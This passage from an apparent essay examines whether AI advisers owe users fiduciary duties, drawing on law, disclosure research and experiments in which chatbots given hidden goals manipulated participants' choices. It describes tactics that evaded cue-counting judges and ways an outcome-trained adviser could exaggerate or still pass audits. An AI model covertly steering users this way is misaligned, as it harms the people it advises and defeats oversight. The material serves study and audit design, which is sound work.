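A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, they must neutralise it, which means preventing it from influencing their judgement. If they can't do that either, they must stop the activity.

Lange recommends neutralising conflicts by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. He also recommends independent reviews of training, records of why the developer made each decision, and named people accountable for those decisions. But he doubts that this is enough for today's commercial assistants. A financial adviser can in principle ignore a commission because it is separate from the advice, whereas the conflict is built into an assistant's advice if engagement is part of what training maximises. Lange concludes that developers who can't separate engagement from the advice must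 stop optimising for engagement.

The developer could eliminate the knee adviser's stake by using a disinterested predictor or a judge who never sees the patient's results. It could try to neutralise the stake with path-specific objectives, so that the adviser would still learn from pain scores but earn nothing for raising them through fear. If the developer couldn't estimate those scores well enough to rely on them, it would have to stop offering this adviser, though it could still offer one trained in another way.

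### The case against information fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries" that owe fiduciary duties to their users. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen object that the idea could make people complacent about these companies' power and draw support away from stronger regulation.

*Symposium*, a post on a law blog, summarises three of the arguments against treating Facebook as a fiduciary for its users. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Facebook also gives people access to a communications network, rather than applying professional expertise to their problems as a doctor does. Finally, a fiduciary's clients understand and approve the main terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggest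 that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it classifies their interests and traits.

The point about shareholders applies better to an AI adviser than the point about expertise, because the adviser judges individual cases, such as a particular knee. One possible reply to the shareholder point is that the company would owe its duties to users, while the directors owe theirs to shareholders. This removes the formal contradiction, but a company that earns more when users stay longer would still have a reason to interpret its duty to them narrowly. Lange answers the critics mainly by narrowing his claim. His argument covers only assistants that people use for a long time, and he offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

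The objection about consent seems the hardest to answer because few users of a chatbot know what its training rewards, and even the developer may not know what the chatbot has learned from those rewards.

### What current law requires

Erickson wrote in mid-2026 that fiduciary duty does not extend to conversational AI. If a user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, a chatbot could favour the advertiser without telling the user. Lange's argument is about what developers morally owe users and how developers should organise themselves, so it doesn't establish that a user could sue.

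The law on particular professions can still apply, as Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) show for investment advice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, a firm whose chatbot uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice. The firm must act in the customer's best interests, manage its conflicts and check that the fund is suitable, just as if an employee had given the advice. A chatbot that recommends a provider but no particular fund may fall outside these rules. MiFID II also bans staff incentives to recommend one product when another would serve the customer better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product.

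In the United States, the rules depend on the kind of firm. Investment advisers covered by the Investment Advisers Act owe fiduciary duties. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which they can't satisfy through disclosure alone.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely but requires less on this point. Since August 2026 it has generally required that users be told they are dealing with an AI system, but not whose interests the system serves. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, discussed earlier, applies only under strict conditions.

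### Whether the user's own good result can be a conflict

An adviser rewarded when its user does well seems to have the motive that loyalty demands. Lange agrees that a reward signal creates no conflict of interest if it tracks the user's benefit. Satisfaction ratings measure that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of care. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows that the ratings mislead and leaves them uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to revenue create a conflict from the start.

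The pain score tracks benefit for patient B. For patient A, the parent with the small child, it favours surgery although physiotherapy is worth more. If the developer earns the same whatever A chooses, it has made a mistake about what A values, and the duty of care requires it to look for such mistakes. If it then discovers the problem but keeps the score because high averages help sell the service to other clinics, it is putting its own interest before A's.

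A fee for each operation would give the adviser a conflict of interest with both patients, even though B should have surgery anyway. B can't tell whether the adviser recommended surgery because it suits B or because it pays, and the trustee's case shows that a good result doesn't remove a conflict. The fiduciary test is stricter here than a comparison of outcomes, since we would find nothing wrong with B's treatment if we looked only at the result.

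Automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, often charge a percentage of the money they manage instead of a commission on sales, but they can still have conflicts of interest. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, report that many services favour funds from their own parent company, some earn money from the way they route orders, and the questions they ask new customers may steer those customers towards premium services.

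Paying the developer a share of the benefit aligns its interests with the user's only partly, as happens with lawyers who work for a share of the damages. Suppose a lawyer will receive a third, and the client can settle today for $90,000 or go to trial for an average of $120,000. The trial is worth $20,000 more to the client and $10,000 more to the lawyer, who might have to work another 200 hours to earn it. The lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend settling. A developer who bears the full cost of long conversations but receives only part of their benefit has a similar reason to keep them short.

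Training also optimises the average outcome across users, while a fiduciary owes duties to each person. In the clinic described earlier, pressing everybody towards surgery left patients better off on average, but only because the B patients gained more than the A patients lost. A doctor couldn't justify bad advice to one patient by pointing to another's recovery, and neither could a developer with the same duties. Lange leaves conflicts between users' interests for later work.

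### A doctor's interest in a patient's cells

The duty to disclose a personal interest is clearest in medicine, where the standard example is *Moore v. Regents of University of California*, a 1990 decision of the Supreme Court of California. In 1976, David Golde, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, advised his patient John Moore, who had leukaemia, to have his spleen removed. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to use parts of the spleen for research and didn't tell him. For years afterwards, Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood and other samples, believing his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells and became an inventor on the university's patent. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

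The court had to decide whether these claims, if true, would give Moore a case. It held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose personal research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgement. This duty applied even though Moore may have needed the operation. The court reasoned that such an interest can influence a doctor unconsciously, and that a reasonable patient would want to know about it. It acknowledged that disclosure might distract patients from their health, but thought patients should decide for themselves where their interests lie.

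A developer that trains an adviser on outcomes has a research interest much like Golde's. To learn which messages work, it has to try different ones on patients. A patient who receives the less promising message helps the developer advise later patients better, but their own treatment may suffer. The court similarly worried that a doctor with a research interest might be tempted to order a test that is useful to science but does little for the patient. A developer can therefore have a stake to disclose even if it earns nothing from surgery.

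But *Moore* gives a patient little basis for suing a developer directly. The court found that the university, another researcher and the companies were not Moore's fiduciaries, because they were not physicians. They could be liable only through Golde's conduct. The developer of a medical chatbot looks more like one of those companies than like Golde. A doctor who passed on the chatbot's recommendation and received part of the developer's income from it would be in Golde's position.

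### The elements of informed consent

Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into five elements. In the knee example they would require the following:

- Disclosure: the developer tells the patient that results train the adviser, and who gains from them.
- Understanding: the patient could explain in their own words how this might affect the advice.
- Voluntariness: the patient can refuse without pressure, and without losing care they need.
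- Competence: the patient is able to make the decision, which severe pain or strong medication might prevent.
- Agreement: the patient actually says yes. Continuing to type does not count.

The elements of informed consent can fail separately. A patient may read an accurate notice and take "we use your results to improve the service" to mean that the advice can only get better. Another may understand the notice but have no other way to get advice before an appointment three months away.

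If the developer charges a flat fee, the notice for the knee adviser could consist of two sentences:

> We train this adviser on the pain scores that patients report six months later, so it may favour surgery and leave out things you care about, such as time off work or being able to lift a child. We earn the same whatever you choose. You can still use the adviser if you keep your results out of training.

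The notice's first sentence gives the direction of the likely bias, because patients can't correct for a bias if they don't know which way it goes. The developer could write that sentence only after testing the adviser, and would have to change it if a later version favoured physiotherapy. The second sentence has to be true, so if a hospital pays the developer for each operation, the notice must give the amount. The choice the notice offers is limited, because patients who keep their own results out of training still receive advice shaped by other people's results.

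### What happens when advisers disclose

Disclosing a conflict of interest can meet a legal requirement without protecting the person being advised. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosure using jars of coins. Some participants estimated a jar's value after a brief look, and earned more the closer they came. Others had a better view and advised them. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimate was high, and they gave inflated figures. When the conflict was disclosed to the estimators, these advisers inflated their figures much further. Estimators discounted the advice too little, so the disclosure could leave them worse off.

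Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why people discount advice too little after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. They would have to work out how far the conflict had shifted the advice and then remove that amount from their own judgement, and both steps are difficult. In one experiment, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses followed the phone numbers, even though they knew the numbers were irrelevant. Patients also tend to believe that conflicts affect doctors in general but not their own doctor. Some people may trust an adviser more for being open, or feel obliged to help once they know what the adviser stands to gain.

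*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two likely causes of the advisers' behaviour in further experiments. One is moral licence, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they have warned the other person. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which they raise their figures to offset the discount they expect that person to apply.

An AI adviser may have no conscience to relieve, but outcome training could produce the second effect without any intention. Suppose patients who have read the notice halve every advantage that the adviser claims for surgery. A claim of 20 points then persuades them as much as a claim of 10 would have without the notice. If patients see the notice while the adviser is being trained, exaggerated claims earn more reward than accurate ones and become more common. Patients would also undervalue accurate claims, so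 Patient B would count a real ten-point advantage as five. Nobody seems to have tested this with an outcome-trained adviser. The remedy would be to check the claims themselves, because a stronger warning would only lead the adviser to exaggerate more.

### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

Greubel and colleagues tested disclosure with a chatbot. Participants in an online experiment first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units per period, the two are equally good when

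(x − 2) × 0.91 = (x − 6) × 0.97

which gives x ≈ 66.7. Below that amount the first provider is better however the index moves, and above it the second is. One choice was therefore always a mistake, whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly assigned it a provider to promote and gave it no instructions on how to persuade. They presented it to some investors as a neutral AI adviser. They told others that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Another group took advice from human participants and knew that these advisers earned a commission.

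| Source of advice | Right choice when it promoted the better fund | Right choice when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose correctly. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference in either direction.

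If we weight the two cases equally, investors with the bank's chatbot chose correctly 62.6% of the time, about as often as investors with no advice. But they chose the promoted fund 77.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if promotion had no effect, so on average the advice benefited the bank without helping the investors.

Knowledge didn't protect participants either. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund.

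These findings may not generalise. The disclosure was incomplete, since investors didn't know how large the bonus was or which choice would trigger it. They could suspect the chatbot but couldn't tell which way to correct for its bias. The notice for the knee adviser would give a direction, but that may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly weaken chatbots' influence on shoppers. Also, by the experiment's payment formula, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than ten pence on average, and people might examine advice about a pension or an operation more carefully. Finally, the chatbot was following an instruction to promote a fund. It hadn't learned to do so from results or adapted to the disclosure.

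Some laboratory studies find that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest is usually sincere, and an outcome-trained adviser may produce slanted messages without any plan to deceive, so neither gives people such a clear signal.

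Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure may help by changing the discloser's behavior. A developer who has to print "we earn $200 if you have surgery" above every conversation might prefer to give up the $200, or might restructure the payment so that the rule no longer covers it. Cain found that people avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure even when avoiding them is costly.

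Greubel and colleagues suggest that when two products offer the same benefits, a firm shouldn't recommend one that always pays less unless it documents a reason specific to the customer. This rule doesn't depend on the user noticing anything, and it would have caught every bad recommendation in their experiment. It would catch few in the knee example, where surgery is better for some patients and physiotherapy for others, often for reasons only the patient knows.

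### What a user can consent to

Consent can make otherwise objectionable influence acceptable. A patient who knows they will skip their exercises can ask the adviser for a stern reminder every morning for six weeks. The reminders would be nagging if the patient had refused them, but this patient chose them, knows how they work and can stop them. A patient can also agree to let the developer use their results for training, or try two honest explanations on different patients to see which is clearer.

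The law also sometimes lets people consent to a conflict of interest. Erickson quotes a definition of loyalty that forbids self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent". A patient who knows that the developer earns a fee from surgery might accept this because the adviser is free to use. But that consent would cover only the fee, so the developer would still owe the patient competent advice.

Consenting to whatever forms of influence may emerge from training is much harder. Nobody can disclose a technique that nobody has identified, and "this adviser may influence you in ways we can't predict" gives the patient too little information to weigh. The patient can reasonably accept some uncertainty, as people do when they enter a clinical trial, but trial researchers watch for harm and stop if they find it. A developer who relied on such general consent would need to do the same.

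A warning at the start also loses its effect over time. Lange points out that users forget it or assume it doesn't apply to the present exchange. He therefore argues that a developer can't discharge its duty of candour just by warning users that an assistant tends to flatter them, and that the assistant must also stop flattering them.

Timing also matters because if the adviser first makes the patient afraid of becoming housebound and then asks whether the patient minds being frightened, the answer may result from the fear. The developer should ask before the conversation starts and allow the patient to withdraw later. Agreement given only after the conversation is weak evidence, much as the lawyer's satisfaction with nursing couldn't show that her adviser had been right to change what she wanted.

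Consent to one version of an adviser doesn't automatically extend to the next. Lange cites research on a companion chatbot whose developer changed its behaviour without telling users. After the change, the share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. A developer could ask for consent again after changes that matter to the decision, such as a new reward, a new source of income or a marked shift towards one treatment. Asking after every round of training would be absurd, and people would soon stop reading the requests.

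A patient can't consent on behalf of other people either. If the adviser raises its score by getting a relative to take over the housework, or a surgeon to operate on the patient ahead of others with greater need, those people haven't consented and have probably never seen the notice.

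## Testing whether an adviser informs or steers

The developer of the knee adviser has to find out whether the adviser favours surgery before it can warn patients about this. It can examine how the adviser exerts influence, for example by counting appeals to fear in its messages, or it can examine the effects by asking patients afterwards what they believe and what they chose. The two methods can give different results, because a frightening message may change nobody's mind and a friendly, unobjectionable one may lead thousands of people to the wrong treatment.

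### A covert goal in three domains

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind say that manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's reasoning even if it fails. It does "outcome harm" only if the person also ends up with beliefs or choices that are bad for them. The researchers measured both harms in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

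Each participant considered a question from one of three domains. In public policy, participants considered a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less risky. All participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the question, and gave their view again.

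About a third of the participants read information cards, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers had given the model a covert goal, such as moving the participant towards the risky fund. In half of these conversations they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment compared two slanted sources of information.

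Afterwards, participants could use what they believed was their own bonus money to act on their view. They could donate it to a campaign group, stake it on their investment strategy, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement.

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. The effects on participants, calculated from the study's counts, were as follows:

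| Result | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The "changed sides" rows cover only people who at first leaned against the option that the model or the cards promoted. The model did best in finance, the only domain where it significantly increased spending. In health, the model given only a covert goal changed no more minds than the cards did, and it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety rules on health may have made it less engaging. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus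 group, were also unusually persuasive. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results well in another.

How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. In the policy domain, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with such cues but made no significant difference to what participants believed, signed or donated. Participants tended to change their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model maligned some group or cast doubt on the user's other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

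If appeals to fear do backfire, training on outcomes would lead an adviser to use them less and keep whatever works better. An auditor who only counted manipulative cues might then find fewer of them even as the adviser's influence grew.

Cues are also hard to count. The AI judge correctly labelled 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of mostly borderline cases. Experts who labelled a small sample of the difficult replies agreed weakly with the AI judge and not at all with laypeople.

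The study can't show what an adviser would learn from outcomes, because the researchers assigned the model's goals by prompt. They knew which way it would push and could have stopped it by deleting a few sentences. If an adviser had learned from pain scores to favour surgery, its developer might not know about the bias and couldn't remove it by deleting instructions. The adviser would also use techniques that had worked on earlier patients, which could be more effective than those a model improvises from an instruction. The study also doesn't show whether people were right to change their minds, because the choices between two funds and between two supplements had no correct answer.

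### Hidden objectives with a known best option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate four options, one designed to be the best, before and after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one scenario, an imaginary buyer wants a fitness tracker. One tracker suits the buyer's needs and budget. The others are a probable scam, a model with expensive extras, and a cheap one whose subscription eventually takes the cost over budget. Other scenarios concern emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, and offer one constructive response and three harmful ones.

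A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative version had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. This resembles an outcome reward, but the points appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the model.

In the shopping scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 28.3% after talking to the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Moves towards the best option while shopping fell from 31.7% with the neutral version to 5.3% with the manipulative one. Because people often moved to a harmful option even when the adviser had no hidden objective, an auditor needs a comparison group before attributing such moves to the adviser's stake.

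A third version had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. It was no more effective, at 59.6% and 41.5%, but users seemed to find it more suspicious. 28.9% of its shoppers mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative version without the list. Most users of each version called it helpful, so complaints and satisfaction ratings would have revealed little about the manipulation.

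This third version mostly used pleasant tactics. In the shopping scenarios, about 82% of its replies relied on promising good feelings, changing the subject, presenting drawbacks as benefits, or charm, none of which is among DeepMind's eight cues. Urgency, guilt and undermining the user's judgement, which are on DeepMind's list, together made up less than 9%. Counting those cues would therefore have missed most of what this chatbot did.

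The participants were choosing for an imaginary person and risked nothing themselves, so the effects could be smaller when people decide about their own money.

### Belief shift and live warnings

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave GPT-4o hidden goals that were either harmful or prosocial. They measured belief shift, which is how far a person's rating of a statement moves during a conversation. The 1,035 participants asked everyday questions. On a question about money, for example, one harmful goal was to steer the user towards spending and sponsored products, and the opposite, prosocial goal was to point out cheaper alternatives.

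Chatbots given harmful goals moved participants' beliefs about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. Chatbots given prosocial goals did not reliably move beliefs, perhaps because many participants already agreed with what the chatbot was promoting. Giving the model personal information about the user made no significant difference. Existing methods for detecting manipulation in text were poor indicators of how far beliefs had moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the movement directly, but the best correlation was only 0.46.

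Some of the same researchers then tested warnings given during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

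Nearly four-fifths of the chatbot's effect disappeared when warnings showed people how it was trying to influence them. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether similar warnings would also make people reject honest advice. Many of those who saw the warnings didn't openly resist. About 40% of their messages simply continued the conversation, and they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

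These warnings would be hard to give about an outcome-trained adviser, because one that has learned from pain scores which messages work may never write down a plan. In the experiment, the labels came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, in which it chose its tactic. Smith and colleagues also tried a classifier that was given only the text, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

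### Reversing the reward

In all four studies, the researchers chose the model's goal in advance, but a developer who trains an adviser on outcomes has to find out what the adviser has learned from the reward. The three tests below are proposals for doing this, and each can give the wrong answer.

The developer can train two versions of the same model, changing only which result earns the reward, and compare their advice to identical users. One version of the knee adviser would learn from pain scores at six months, which favour surgery, and the other from scores at six weeks, which favour physiotherapy. Patients' reasons for choosing a treatment don't depend on when the clinic collects its scores, so those reasons can't explain a difference in the advice.

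Both versions then answer the same 200 stored questions, with the same patient records attached. If the first recommends surgery to 70% of these users and the second to 40%, then

effect of the stake = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The stake accounts for 30 percentage points. The patients are the same, so differences between them can't explain the gap. The fund-choice experiment described earlier used the same logic when it randomly assigned which provider a chatbot promoted, although it did this with a prompt.

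The 30 points are a net figure. Of the 200 patients, 65 might get a recommendation for surgery only from the first version and five only from the second. The net difference would be 60 patients, or 30%, but the choice of reward would have changed the advice for 70, or 35%.

The gap also doesn't show which version is steering. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that opposite goals can have unequal effects, so the developer should add a third version with no outcome reward. If that version recommends surgery to 45% of the patients, the six-month reward adds 25 points and the six-week reward subtracts five. The developer should also train each version several times, since two versions with the same reward may differ by chance.

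The test needs only the recommendations. It is safe for patients because nobody has to follow them, and nobody has to wait six months. By the formula used earlier for comparing success rates, detecting a gap of 30 percentage points would take about 40 patients per version, and detecting a gap between 45% and 40% would take about 1,500. Training is the main expense, and an outside auditor would need the developer's help to run the test.

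A manipulative adviser would pass this test if its manipulation didn't affect the recommendation. For example, both versions might recommend surgery to 45% of patients and tell all of them that high scores help keep the service free. The gap between their surgery recommendation rates would be zero, even though both versions were manipulating patients to get better scores.

An honest adviser could fail this test because the results used to reward it also inform it about the treatments. A version that has learned only from six-week scores may recommend physiotherapy because the evidence it has seen favours it. To prevent this, the developer can give both versions the results from both dates as background information and vary only the score used in the reward. Alternatively, the developer could add an arbitrary bonus for recommending one treatment, which provides no evidence about which treatment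 works better. Testing with a bonus would show whether the training method produces steering, but not how much steering the clinic's real reward produces.

### Checking whether beliefs became more accurate

Measuring how far someone's belief moves doesn't show whether an adviser taught or misled them. A 15-point move was bad in Smith and colleagues' experiment because the researchers had chosen a harmful goal, but a knee patient whose belief moves that far may simply have learned something.

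The developer can instead ask patients for their estimates before and after the conversation and compare both with the evidence. Let b be the patient's estimate beforehand, b′ the estimate afterwards and q the best available figure. Then

gain in accuracy = (b − q)² − (b′ − q)²

Suppose surgery helps 80% of similar patients, and a patient's first guess is 50%. If a frank account moves the guess to 78%, the gain is 0.09 − 0.0004 = 0.0896. If an exaggerated message moves it to 95%, the gain is 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.0675. Both gains are positive because even 95% is closer to 80% than the first guess was. The developer therefore has to compare the adviser with another source of information. If the clinic's leaflet typically moves such patients to 75%, for a gain of 0.0875, the exaggerated message informs them less well than the leaflet.

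The choice of questions also matters. An adviser could give a patient true but one-sided facts about surgery that make the patient's estimate of its success very accurate. Asking how long the patient expects to go without lifting anything heavy would expose what the adviser left out. People who know the treatments and have no stake in the results should therefore write the questions before seeing the adviser's messages.

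An adviser that explains both treatments accurately and then nags the patient would pass even if the list of questions were perfect, because nagging doesn't make the patient's beliefs less accurate.

A test of whether a patient's beliefs become more accurate can fail an honest adviser whose evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose the best study available puts a treatment's success rate at 70%, the adviser reports this faithfully, and better data later show that the rate is 80%. A patient who had guessed 80% and then accepted the adviser's figure would be less accurate after the conversation. Judging the adviser by what it could have known at the time would fix this problem, but the test could still fail an honest adviser whose patient misunderstood a correct explanation.

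### Asking users to endorse the influence

The developer can also explain to users how the adviser influenced them and ask whether they accept that influence. In a similar test, Smith and colleagues told participants after the conversation that the chatbot had been prompted to manipulate them, revealed its hidden goal, and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell whether or not participants had seen warnings. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general also declined over the study, which may be a drawback of such tests.

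They asked what people thought of the advice, which isn't quite the same as asking whether people found the influence acceptable. A patient can think advice is accurate and still object to how the adviser delivered it, or think it is poor and have no objection to the delivery.

Messages from an outcome-trained adviser are harder to explain fully, because the developer may not know why they work. But the developer can show patients the plain description they would otherwise have received, and report how many people choose surgery after each version (in the earlier example, 30% after the plain description and 90% after the pressing message). It would then ask patients whether they are content to have received the pressing message and whether they want to reconsider. This has to happen before the operation, while they can still change their minds.

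Some people will object to almost any message once they learn that a company measured its effect on them. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that receives plain evidence and then an equally detailed explanation of how it affected them. If 85% of that group accept the influence but only 50% of those who received a high-pressure message do, the 35-point difference is more informative than the 50% alone.

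A manipulative adviser passes the test if it has changed the standards people use to judge it. Suppose the lawyer from the earlier example went into nursing because an adviser spent months flattering her about her caring nature. She might learn everything the adviser did and still be grateful. The developer could describe the method to similar people who haven't been exposed to it and ask whether they would accept it, though they might have good reasons of their own to judge it differently than she does.

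An honest adviser can fail a test of whether users endorse its advice simply because the advice is unwelcome. If it correctly tells a patient that their knee still hurts because they have been skipping their exercises, the patient may resent the message and refuse to endorse it, even after seeing the evidence. In the experiments on quarrels described earlier, people gave lower ratings to replies that criticised them.

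An adviser that makes patients fond of it might pass all three tests. It could recommend the same treatments under either reward and explain them accurately, and patients would probably approve of how it treats them because of that fondness. The harm would come later, when they followed a bad recommendation without checking it. To catch this, the developer would have to repeat the reliance measures over several months and see whether patients still reject wrong advice.
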